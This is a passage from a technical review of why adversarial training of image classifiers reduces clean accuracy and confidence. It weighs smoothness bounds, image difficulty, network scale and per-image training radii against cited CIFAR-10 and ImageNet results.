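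Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes lie far apart, which also suggests that the classes overlap less. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. In a second paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), they allow the classifier's answer to change in a small share of the region. This raises the limit on robust accuracy, and the best strategy is to choose the most common label among an image's neighbours.

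A limit on accuracy under attack does not by itself imply errors on clean images. In the example of the line, a boundary at 1 is one of the best choices under attack and still classifies every clean point correctly. But suppose A has three times as many points as B near the boundary. Moving the boundary from 1 to 1.1 then protects all of A but exposes more of B, and halves the total number of points that an attacker can get wrong. The best robust classifier now misclassifies only the clean points of B within 0.1 of class A, which are exactly the points of B with a counterfactual example inside the training radius.

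For two classes, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that, if the classifier can take any form, the best robust classifier differs from the best standard one only within a limited distance of the border between the classes. This distance shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, depending on how regular the standard classifier is. When $\varepsilon$ is small, errors due to robustness alone should therefore occur close to the border, as expected under the hypothesis.

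Changes of true class may be too rare to explain most of the accuracy lost in robust training. Bartoldson and colleagues found a clear change of class in just under 3% of CIFAR-10 test images, whereas the classifier that Yeats and colleagues trained at an L2 radius of 2 lost about 35 percentage points of clean test accuracy. An L2 radius of 2 allows many perturbations that exceed an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and a search designed to change the true class would find more cases. But unless such a search found about ten times as many, most of the lost accuracy must have another cause.

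## Smoothness as an explanation of low confidence

A robust classifier could lose confidence near counterfactual examples even if it uses every semantic feature. Adversarial training makes a classifier's output change more slowly as the image changes. "Cat" and "dog" have equal probabilities at the boundary between them, so if the output changes slowly, neither can have a very high probability close to the boundary. A classifier that correctly labels both a cat image and its dog counterfactual must have a boundary somewhere between them, so the closer the two images are, the less confident it can be about them.

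### The bound for two classes

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of "cat" when "dog" is the only alternative. The log-odds are

$$z(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

They are zero at the boundary, positive on the cat side and negative on the dog side. Suppose that they change by at most $L$ per unit of L2 distance. A cat at distance $b$ from the boundary then has log-odds of at most $Lb$. If its counterfactual example is at distance $d$ and the boundary lies halfway, $b = d/2$ and

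$$p(x) \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-Ld/2}}$$

| Distance to the counterfactual example | Highest possible confidence, $L = 2$ | Highest possible confidence, $L = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 88% | above 99.999% |
| 3 | 95% | above 99.999% |

With ten classes, the same limit applies to confidence in the predicted class, provided that the difference between any two scores changes by at most $L$ per unit. This is because the ratio of the two highest probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their scores, and the two probabilities sum to at most 1.

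Because this is only an upper limit, images in a plot of confidence against distance may have any confidence if their counterfactual examples are distant, but none with a very close one should have high confidence. If an image had 99% confidence and a counterfactual example at a distance of 1, $L$ would have to be at least 9.2, or the boundary would have to be more than halfway to the counterfactual example.

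### Why adversarial training lowers the slope

A classifier can resist attacks even if $L$ is large. Multiplying all its scores by ten makes $L$ ten times as large and brings its confidence close to 100%, but does not change any of its predictions, even on attacked images. The training loss keeps $L$ small by heavily penalizing confident errors on attacked images.

Suppose that half of the cats are 3 units from the boundary, the other half are 0.5 units from it, and the training radius is 1. The log-odds rise by $L$ per unit of distance from the boundary. An attack brings the distant cats to within 2 units of the boundary and pushes the near ones 0.5 units past it, so the adversarial training loss is

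$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-2L}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{0.5L})$$

The loss under attack is lowest when $L$ is about 0.86. At that value, the classifier's confidence in the true class on clean images is 93% for the distant cats and 61% for the near ones. Without an attack, increasing $L$ always lowers the loss, and both figures approach 100%. The robust and standard classifiers use the same feature, put the boundary in the same place, and differ only in how steeply the output changes.

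The mechanism applies only if some images lie within the training radius of the classifier's own boundary, and many do. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Yeats and colleagues trained at radius 0.5 lost about 30 percentage points of test accuracy under an attack of the same size, so about 30% of the test images were classified correctly but lay within 0.5 of the boundary.

### Smoothness, accuracy and robustness

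The nearest-class classifier that Yang and colleagues used to prove that robustness and accuracy are compatible is also smooth. For two classes at least $2r$ apart, its answer depends only on the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{dogs}) - \mathrm{dist}(x,\text{cats})}{2r}$$

where "dist" is the distance to the nearest member of a class. The function is at least 1 on every cat and at most −1 on every dog, and it changes by at most $1/r$ per unit.

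The value of $f$ can also serve as the log-odds. With $r = 0.5$, the slope is at most 2. A cat at a distance of 1 from the nearest dog then gets a confidence of 73%, and one at a distance of 3 gets 95%, as in the table above. This classifier makes no errors on either class and uses everything that separates them, yet its confidence is lower near the other class. A correlation between confidence and CE distance is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has lost a semantic feature.

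Yang and colleagues also measured how steep real networks are. For each test image they searched for the perturbation, within an L-infinity radius of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, that changed the network's outputs most in proportion to its size. They then averaged this ratio over the images. The comparison included gradient regularization, which penalizes steep outputs directly, and TRADES, which penalizes changes of output within the radius:

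| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average steepness | Accuracy on clean training images | Accuracy on clean test images | Test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.7 | 100% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.5 | 94.9% | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, weak penalty | 28.0 | 99.8% | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 13.1 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 48.6% |

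Adversarial training made the network about 16 times less steep. The steepness figures behind this ratio sum the changes in all ten outputs and use a different norm, so they are not values of $L$ for the bound, but they confirm that adversarial training flattens the output.

Greater smoothness did not always lower accuracy. The strong TRADES penalty halved the steepness compared with the weak one and lowered clean test accuracy by only half a percentage point. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and adding it to the strong penalty on SVHN lowered the steepness from 5.2 to 3.3 and raised clean test accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, particularly their poor generalisation, and is not an inevitable result of smoothness.

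Smoothness alone can explain low confidence but not misclassification. As long as the boundary is in the right place, even the flattest classifier gives the true class a probability of more than 50%. But Yeats and colleagues also found that robust classifiers misclassify clean training images with close counterfactual examples, which means the boundary must be in the wrong place for those images.

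### Distance to the classifier's own boundary

The bound concerns the distance to the classifier's own boundary, not to a change of true class. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) ran an attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a robust classifier's answer. They ranked the images by the size of that perturbation and compared this with a ranking by the difference between the classifier's two highest scores, which largely determines confidence in the predicted class.

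For ten classifiers trained under the L2 norm, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between an image's distance from the boundary and its difference in scores was 0.66 to 0.80. This means that in 83% to 90% of image pairs, the image farther from the boundary also had the larger difference in scores. The comparable figure for CE distance and confidence on CIFAR-10 was about 71%. Distance to the classifier's own boundary thus seems to predict its certainty better than distance to a real change of class does, although the 71% comes from other classifiers and relies on a noisy average distance.

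Smoothness alone does not guarantee a strong correlation. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, a limit on the slope still allows an image far from the boundary to have a smaller difference in scores than a nearer one. Two of the 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers they tested under the L-infinity norm had much weaker correlations, of 0.28 and 0.43. They suggest that the other classifiers roughly preserve distances, at least in the direction of the boundary.

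### How underconfident robust classifiers are

If adversarial training lowers the overall slope, confidence should fall on most images, not just those near counterfactual examples. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) reports how far confidence in the predicted class falls short of accuracy. On clean test images, 14 of 15 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were underconfident by 9 to 39 percentage points, and seven of eight ImageNet classifiers by 6 to 19 points. The CIFAR-10 classifier with the largest gap was right on about 86% of images, so its average confidence was about 47%.

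Training affects the gap even when the network design stays the same. Two classifiers with the same 70-layer WideResNet design were underconfident by 9 and 27 points. The more underconfident one was more accurate on both clean and attacked images, so low confidence is a poor guide to how much useful information a classifier has lost.

Ledda and colleagues also offer a proof for two classes. If a fraction $q$ of identical images belong to class A and an attack can move the classifier's probability by $\beta$, the best probability of A on the clean image is

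$$q - \beta(2q-1)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this gives 74% instead of 90%. The proof takes $\beta$ as given, but training can reduce it. A classifier whose output is flat around each image has $\beta = 0$ and loses no confidence there. The formula explains why a classifier that is still vulnerable to attack should be underconfident, but it doesn't show that the classifier has to remain vulnerable.

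Grabinski and colleagues report a mean calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the robust classifiers and 0.67 for the standard ones. Calibration error usually means the average gap between confidence and accuracy among images with similar confidence. By that definition, a network that is nearly certain of every prediction and right 95% of the time has an error of about 0.05. The 0.67 must come from another version of the measure, and their general formula allows versions in which the worst-calibrated images dominate. These figures are therefore not comparable with those from other studies.

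Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, divided all of a network's scores by one constant, chosen to minimize the calibration error. On CIFAR-10, the remaining error was 1.0% for a standard network and 2.2% for robust ones with L2 training radii of 0.25 and 0.5. These small errors suggest that much of the underconfidence comes from the overall scale of the scores. For two classes, however, dividing the scores by a constant cannot change which images are more certain than others, so the link between confidence and CE distance could remain.

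Network design also affects confidence. Most networks in the comparison by Grabinski and colleagues used ReLU, a function that sets negative signals to zero. One robust network that used an adjustable function instead kept high confidence in correct predictions and had much lower confidence in wrong ones. Changing how the network shrinks its internal images had a similar effect. Two other designs, one of which normalizes features and weights, had unusually low confidence both with and without adversarial training, so factors other than adversarial training can also lower confidence.

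More recent studies try to correct underconfidence. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, note that earlier work rarely addressed it. They generate examples that expose underconfidence and add them to adversarial training to improve both robustness and calibration. *CalCErt* (2026) uses a limit on the slope to bound how far an attack can worsen calibration in medical image classification. It stresses that a classifier can keep the right answer under attack while its confidence changes greatly. Neither study relates confidence to the distance from a counterfactual example.

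### A pattern that saturation may hide

Standard classifiers may rank images by confidence in a similar order to robust ones, but with differences too small to see. In the table for the bound, moving the counterfactual example from a distance of 1 to a distance of 3 raises the highest possible confidence from 73% to 95% when $L = 2$, but by less than 0.005 percentage points when $L = 20$. Nearly all probabilities are then so close to 1 that a few unusual images determine the fitted line. Adversarial training could therefore lower every score and make visible a pattern that standard classifiers already had.

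Standard classifiers' confidence also indicates which images are difficult. Grabinski and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, this happened 93% of the time for a standard WideResNet, and 88% and 90% of the time for two robust versions. The standard network's confidence therefore ranked correct predictions above wrong ones at least as well as the robust networks' did, even though most of its probabilities were close to 1.

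A fairer comparison would use log-odds or ranks, which saturation does not compress. If the log-odds of standard classifiers followed CE distance as closely as those of robust ones, adversarial training would have revealed a pattern that standard classifiers already had. A weaker match would be harder to interpret. The nearest boundary of a standard classifier usually lies in the direction of an adversarial example, so its log-odds might not follow CE distance even if the classifier used every semantic feature.

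### Confidence along the path to a counterfactual example

The smoothness and invariance explanations predict different labels for the counterfactual example. A smooth classifier with a well-placed boundary would label the new image a dog with low confidence, while a classifier that ignores the difference would still label it a cat. Robust classifiers often keep the source label, which favours the invariance explanation.

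But a smooth boundary in the wrong place could also produce this result. Suppose a cat image and its dog counterfactual are 1 unit apart, and the boundary is 1.2 units from the cat image in the same direction. The classifier labels both images "cat", although its output changes steadily from one to the other. It also labels real dogs just on the cat side of the boundary "cat", which would explain errors on clean training images.

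The probability of "cat" along the straight line between the two images distinguishes these cases:

| Classifier | Original cat | Halfway | Dog counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, boundary halfway ($L = 2$) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Smooth, boundary at 1.2 ($L = 2$) | 92% | 80% | 60% |
| Nearly invariant (log-odds fall by 0.2) | 62% | 60% | 57% |

Moving the boundary beyond the counterfactual example raises confidence in the original, because the original is then farther from the boundary. If a classifier is unsure of a cat and still calls its dog counterfactual a cat, the log-odds of "cat" can fall only slightly from the original to the counterfactual. If confidence in the original is 60%, they fall by less than 0.41. Low confidence in an image and a retained label on its counterfactual are therefore much stronger evidence of invariance together than either is alone.

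A misplaced boundary should also cause different errors in each direction. If it lies too far towards the dogs, cat images changed into dogs will keep the label "cat", while dog images changed into cats will switch to "cat" too early. Invariance to the features that separate the two classes would preserve the original label in both directions. Counting retained labels separately for cat-to-dog and dog-to-cat changes would help distinguish these explanations using the existing examples.

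Yeats and colleagues report results for the original images and the counterfactual examples, the two ends of the path. To measure what happens between them, one would take an image $x$ and its counterfactual example $x_{CE}$ and form

$$x_t = x + t\,(x_{CE} - x)$$

for values of $t$ from 0 to 1, and somewhat beyond 1 to find a boundary that lies past the counterfactual example. At each point, the measurement would record the difference between the scores for the source and target classes, which does not saturate as probabilities do. The same images should go through the standard classifier and the robust ones at every training radius. People would also have to label the images along the path, since a blend of a cat and a dog may look like neither.

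A small slope along this path would not establish invariance, because a classifier with a low overall scale has small slopes everywhere. The slope should therefore be compared with the steepest one an attack can find near the same image. Some difference between the two slopes is normal, however. Yang describes robust networks whose predictions stay the same over long distances towards natural images from outside the training classes, although an attack can change them over a much shorter distance.

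Robust classifiers also appear to respond to some semantic changes. Augustin and colleagues note that L2-robust networks tend to change their answer when features of the new class appear in the image. But their search, like that of Gaziv and colleagues, follows a classifier's gradient, so it cannot reveal changes that the classifier ignores. Paths to diffusion-generated examples avoid this bias, and paths to own-class examples at the same distance would show how much the scores change when the class stays the same.

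## Hard images and limited training as explanations

CE distance could predict low confidence without causing it. Some images are hard to learn because they are unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, and such images may also lie close to other classes. A small or briefly trained network would probably fail on these images first. This could produce the correlation that Yeats and colleagues measured even if close counterfactual examples did not force the classifier to ignore anything.

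### What adversarial training fails to memorise

A network can learn to recognise a typical cat from the other cats in the training set, but it has to memorise a cat that looks like none of them. Feldman and Zhang devised a score for this. They compare how often networks give an image $x_i$ its label $y_i$ after training with and without that image:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P\big[f_{S}(x_i) = y_i\big] - P\big[f_{S\setminus i}(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

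Here $f_S$ is a network trained on the whole training set $S$, and $f_{S\setminus i}$ is one trained on all of $S$ except image $i$. If networks classify an image of an unusual cat correctly 98% of the time when they trained on it and 30% of the time when they did not, the image's score is $0.98 - 0.30 = 0.68$.

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, used these scores to argue that adversarial training leaves unusual images unlearned. On CIFAR-10, the training images that a robust network misclassified but a standard one got right had higher scores than usual for their class. The paper also shows pairs of nearly identical images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that the robust network got wrong and the standard one got right. Failing to memorise a training image can therefore reduce accuracy on new images too.

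They report the accuracy of one network design, ResNet-50, on clean CIFAR-10 images at three L2 training radii:

| Training radius (L2) | Clean training images | Clean test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.7 points |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.4 points |

The gap hardly changes, so almost all of the loss in test accuracy already appears on the training images. Yeats and colleagues had mentioned this only as their experience, and these figures support it with a different network.

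Mislabelled images are an extreme case, because a network can fit them only by memorising them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 MNIST training digits, or about 9,000, and roughly 8,100 of those labels were wrong. A standard network fitted every label. A robust one, with an L-infinity radius of 0.3, failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which were wrong. It must still have memorised nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels, so adversarial training made memorisation harder here without preventing it.

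Adversarial training may hardly interfere with fitting hard images when the network is larger. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, a 28-layer WideResNet trained with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 reached almost 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images, both clean and under attack. However, memorising the hard images reduced accuracy on attacked test images. In a smaller network, this accuracy fell from 52.6% to 44.9% as training continued, while accuracy on clean test images rose slightly. Accuracy under attack did not fall this way with small training radii.

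The same study found that images hard for one network tend to be hard for another. It ranked the training images by their loss under attack for two separately trained networks, and the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.85, so about 92% of image pairs were in the same order in both rankings. Difficulty must therefore lie largely in the data. The study attributes this to images that naturally lie near the border between classes, where a label that assigns full confidence to one class is wrong for some of their perturbed versions. This is close to the hypothesis of Yeats and colleagues, so the images that are hard to memorise may partly be those that lie close to counterfactual examples.

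### Images that people disagree about

If difficulty comes from ambiguity, people should disagree about the images that robust classifiers get wrong. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, made it possible to check this by collecting a set of human labels, about 50 per image, for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned those labels into a score for each image:

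$$u = 1 - q_y + \max_{k \ne y} q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of people who chose class $k$ and $y$ is the dataset's own label. If the label is "cat" and 90% of people say "cat" and 10% "dog", the score is $1 - 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2$. At 1, another class is as popular as the official one, and above 1 people prefer the other class.

The ambiguity score averages below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust classifiers misclassify, whatever the norm or training method. The images that standard classifiers misclassify are also more ambiguous than average, so the link between ambiguity and errors isn't specific to adversarial training.

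Strong ambiguity explains few of the errors. When Zhang and Evans removed the 2% of test images with the highest ambiguity scores, all above 0.7, one robust classifier's clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%. The classifier made about 1,030 errors on the full test set and about 950 on the remaining 9,800 images, so it misclassified about 80 of the 200 removed images. Its error rate was about 40% on those images and 10% on the rest, but the 80 errors were only about 8% of the total.

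These human labels cover test images, whereas the correlation between confidence and CE distance comes from training images. However, Yeats and colleagues also generated counterfactual examples for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they classified using the CE distances. Comparing human disagreement, CE distance and the robust classifiers' confidence on those images would show to what extent the ambiguous images are also the ones near counterfactual examples. Memorisation could not affect the result, since the classifiers never trained on these images.

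Images that are hard for people are often easy for networks. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight standard networks with human labels for CIFAR-10 and a set of facial expressions. The rank correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55. All eight networks agreed on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while the human labellers all agreed on 35.7%. The human figure exaggerates the ambiguity, because one careless answer out of about 50 breaks unanimity. Still, controlling for human ambiguity would not remove the same part of the correlation between low confidence and closeness to counterfactual examples as controlling for difficulty for networks.

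### How much of the correlation difficulty could explain

Suppose every image had a score for how easy it is. The partial correlation estimates how strongly distance $d$ and confidence $c$ would still be correlated among images with the same score $h$:

$$r_{dc\cdot h} = \frac{r_{dc} - r_{dh}\,r_{ch}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dh}^2)(1-r_{ch}^2)}}$$

On CIFAR-10, $r^2 = 0.39$ gives $r_{dc} \approx 0.6245$. If the score correlates 0.7 with distance and 0.8 with confidence, the numerator is $0.6245 - 0.56 = 0.0645$, the denominator is about 0.43, and the partial correlation is 0.15. Distance would then account for only about 2% of the variation in confidence that the score leaves unexplained. Other values give very different answers:

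| Correlation of the score with distance | Correlation of the score with confidence | Remaining correlation of distance and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

In the last row, easy images lie slightly *closer* to their counterfactual examples than hard images do. This could happen if the hard images are mostly unusual ones, which can have long CE distances even though robust classifiers have low confidence on them. Unusual images would then weaken the measured correlation, and controlling for them would strengthen it. Ambiguous and mislabelled images should have the opposite effect, because another class is close by or already fits the image.

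Controlling for a poor measure of difficulty removes too little of the confounding. If half of the variance in the first row's difficulty score were random error, the score's correlations would shrink from 0.7 and 0.8 to about 0.49 and 0.57, and the partial correlation would be 0.48 instead of 0.15. Most of the confounding would remain, but the result would look like good support for the hypothesis.

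Controlling for difficulty can also remove part of the effect that the hypothesis predicts. People may disagree about a picture of a cat precisely because a small change would turn the cat into a dog. In that case, a small partial correlation after controlling for their disagreement would not refute the hypothesis. The most useful difficulty score would not also reflect closeness to another class.

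### Two proposed controls

Neither of the following controls appears in the paper by Yeats and colleagues, so both are proposals.

One control is the distance from each image to the examples generated for its own class, which should be large if the image is unusual or the generator reproduces it badly. These examples already exist, so the analysis would need no new images. If distance to other classes' examples still predicts confidence among images with equal own-class distances, the correlation does not come from unusual images or generator error. Mislabelled images should also stand out, because they would be closer to examples of the class they actually show than to examples of their labelled class.

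The other control is standard networks' confidence on images they were not trained on. One could split the training set into ten parts, train a standard network on nine, and record its log-odds for the true class on the tenth, repeating this until every image has a value. Averaging over several rounds would reduce random error. Much of this work may already have been done, because Sanyal and colleagues obtained memorisation scores for all CIFAR-10 training images, and the second term of that score is the accuracy of networks that were not trained on the image.

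Held-out confidence reflects how difficult an image is for networks in general, including how hard it is to tell close classes apart, so controlling for it risks removing too much. Own-class distance has the opposite weakness because it barely measures ambiguity. A correlation that survived both controls would be hard to attribute to difficulty. If it survived only the first, closeness to another class might matter in the same way for standard networks, with adversarial training only making its effect larger or easier to see.

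### Differences between classes

The correlation pools images of all ten classes, and some classes are harder than others. Singh and Pakrashi found that when people disagree about a CIFAR-10 image, the second most popular label is often a similar animal, such as dog for cat or horse for deer. Adversarial training also affects classes unequally. Robust CIFAR-10 classifiers generally do worst on animals such as cats and birds, and best on vehicles such as cars and ships.

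The mix of classes in CIFAR-10 could also contribute to the correlation between distance and confidence. The dataset has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Suppose that turning one animal into another, or one vehicle into another, takes a change of 3, and that crossing between the groups takes 5. An animal then has five close classes and four distant ones, for an average distance of 3.9, while a vehicle has three close and six distant, for an average of 4.3. Animals would have shorter average distances because the dataset contains more kinds of them. If robust classifiers are also less confident on animals, distance and confidence will correlate across the whole dataset even if distance makes no difference among cats or among ships.

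How far this could go depends on how much of the variation lies between classes. Suppose that class accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in both distance and confidence, that the class averages lie exactly on a rising line, and that the correlation inside every class is $w$. The pooled correlation is then

$$r = s + (1-s)\,w$$

| Share of variance due to class | Correlation within classes that gives 0.62 overall |
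|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.53 |
| 40% | 0.37 |
| 62% | 0 |

Class would have to account for about 62% of the variance in each quantity to produce the whole correlation. This seems unlikely, since photographs of cats differ greatly from one another, but a contribution of 0.1 or 0.2 to the correlation is quite possible.

The hypothesis predicts lower confidence on cats because dogs are close, so a difference between classes can be consistent with it. But the classes also differ in colour, background, pose and variety, and ten class averages are too few to separate these causes. A better test is whether the cats closest to dogs lose more confidence than other cats. This only requires calculating the correlation separately for each class, and the same calculation for each digit would be useful on SVHN. The text of the original paper reports neither correlation.

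### Small networks and little data

Yeats and colleagues trained 40-layer WideResNets of width 2 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), and they mention no training data beyond the original images. These networks are tiny by the standards of adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues report that a WideResNet with the same depth and twice the width has 9 million weights. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so a network of width 2 has a little over 2 million. The largest network in the table below has 267 million.

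Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, showed how much larger networks and images from a diffusion model can help. They compared their own classifiers with earlier ones at an L2 radius of 128/255, which is almost exactly 0.5:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Generated training images | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
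| WideResNet-40, width 2 (Yeats and colleagues) | None | 84.9% | 54.7% |
| WideResNet-34, width 10 | None | 88.5% | 73.7% |
| WideResNet-70, width 16 | None | 90.9% | 74.5% |
| WideResNet-70, width 16 | 1 million | 94.5% | 81.2% |
| WideResNet-70, width 16 | 50 million | 95.5% | 84.9% |

AutoAttack, which was used on the last four classifiers, combines four methods and is stronger than the eight-step PGD attack used on the first. The real difference in robustness is therefore even larger than the measured one.

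At this radius, the small network misclassified 15.1% of clean test images and the best one 4.5%. Roughly 70% or more of the small network's errors were therefore avoidable under the same kind of training at the same radius, so close counterfactual examples cannot have forced them. The best robust network was even more accurate on clean images (95.5%) than the small *standard* network (93.1%).

Larger networks and better training produced slightly more than half of the improvement without any generated images, and the rest came with generated images. These images add no human labels, but they fill in the space between the original photographs, which gives the network more examples of where one class ends and another begins.

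*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised accuracy under attack further, to 87.3%, by blocking small deviations of a trained network's internal signals from their averages. Part of this gain may be illusory, because the method hides gradients that attacks rely on, although accuracy also improved under attacks that don't use gradients. Clean accuracy fell only from 95.54% to 95.49%. The blocked deviations were thus useful to an attacker but almost useless for classification, which would be surprising if most of the network's remaining non-robust features were semantic.

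Published classifiers suggest that robustness at a radius of 0.5 requires only a small loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel found 20 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers for this radius, all from 2024 or earlier, with an average clean accuracy of 91.8%. One of them was 0.4 points more accurate than a standard classifier of a related but not identical design. Among pairs with the same design, the smallest loss was 0.8 points.

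No comparable benchmark exists at an L2 radius of 2, where the small network lost about 35 points. Real changes of class are much more plausible within that radius, so the comparison at 0.5 cannot show how much of the larger loss was avoidable. It does show that small networks are a poor guide to the losses that adversarial training makes unavoidable.

The best evidence on training images comes from the L-infinity norm. Amini and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues' largest network, with a radius of 8/255, correctly classified 99.37% of CIFAR-10 training images when clean and 94.69% under attack. It therefore misclassified about 300 of the 50,000 clean images, and any link in this network between misclassification and distance to a counterfactual example could involve only those images.

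This network's confidence could still correlate with CE distance, because a robust network can classify nearly every image correctly and still be unsure about many of them. Testing this would require no new training, only running the L2 version of the network on the 10,000 images with known distances. If the correlation were much weaker than 0.62, underfitting would explain much of the original result. If it were about as strong, the smoothness explanation would gain the most support, because it doesn't require the network to make errors.

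The collapse of training on SVHN may also result from the training method. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on SVHN at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 reached 90.6% accuracy on clean test images. That radius allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, more than three times the radius at which the networks of Yeats and colleagues collapsed. The two limits are not interchangeable, but under either one a perturbation can turn one digit into another only when the digit is very faint, so it is unlikely that only one of them makes the labels unlearnable.

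### What more scale could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far larger networks and more data can take adversarial training. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Better generated images lower both $B$ and $E$. Even the smallest network in the study has nearly three times as many weights as the ones that Yeats and colleagues tested.

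With perfectly realistic images, the estimate of $E$ was 0.48 or 0.52, depending on the form of the equation, which corresponds to an accuracy under attack of about 90%. The best classifier trained in the study, on 500 million images, reached 73.7%. If the extrapolation is right, greater scale could recover roughly 16 of the 26 points still missing, but not the other 10 or so. Reaching human-level performance would take an enormous amount of computation, about $10^{30}$ operations by the study's estimate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the plateau near 90%, and likewise notes that low-quality images limit the benefit of scale.

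Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the remaining 10 points to attacked images that no longer fit their labels, and their human study gives a similar figure. But $E$ includes everything that neither model size nor data can fix, including the limits of one family of networks and one training method, so the 10 points do not measure conflict between classes. The formula also describes accuracy under attack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. It does not predict a classifier's confidence on clean images or how many of them it would still misclassify.

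One of their networks could help to separate the effect of memorisation from that of closeness to a CE. It trained only on generated images and still classified 93.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It never saw the original training photographs, so differences in memorisation could not explain its confidence in them, except where the generator had reproduced one. If that confidence rose with CE distance as strongly as in networks that trained on the photographs, a failure to memorise hard images could not be the main cause of the pattern.

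## Changing the training to test the explanations

A correlation between confidence and CE distance cannot establish what causes the loss of confidence. A better test would remove the supposed conflict from the training and check whether confidence returns. The conflict comes from requiring the classifier to give an image's original label to every input within a fixed distance of it. Researchers have changed the distance, the label and the requirement itself, and some have added images from past the point where the class changes. Most were trying to make classifiers more accurate or more robust, so their changes usually affect more than the conflict.

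### A separate radius for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, described much the same conflict five years before Yeats and colleagues. They observed that the region around a CIFAR-10 training image of a bird can contain pictures of deer. A network that classifies the whole region as "bird" will misclassify any such deer in the test set. They predicted errors on test images, whereas Yeats and colleagues also want to explain errors on training images.

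The method keeps the adversarial training loss but gives each image $x_i$ its own radius $\varepsilon_i$:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_i} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Ideally, each radius would stop just short of the nearest image of another class. Nobody knows that distance in advance, so the rule relies on the network's own answers. On CIFAR-10, with radii in units of 1/255, it works like this:

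1. For the first 5 or 10 epochs, use a radius of 8 for every image. An untrained network guesses, which would make all the radii shrink.
2. After that, attack each image with a radius 1.9 larger than its last one. If the network still answers correctly, the larger radius becomes the candidate.
3. If that attack succeeds, try the old radius. If the network withstands this one, the old radius is the candidate.
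4. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is 1.9 smaller than the old radius.
5. Move the radius a tenth of the way to the candidate. An image with a radius of 8 that withstands the larger attack goes to $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 9.9 = 8.19$.
6. Train on the image perturbed within its new radius. If the network misclassifies the clean image, train on the clean image instead.

| Dataset and network | Radius in training | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy under 1,000-step PGD |
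|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Fixed at 8 | 83.2% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Own radius | 87.3% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Fixed at 8 | 55.1% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Own radius | 63.9% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Fixed at 16 | 51.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Own radius | 62.7% | 22.7% |

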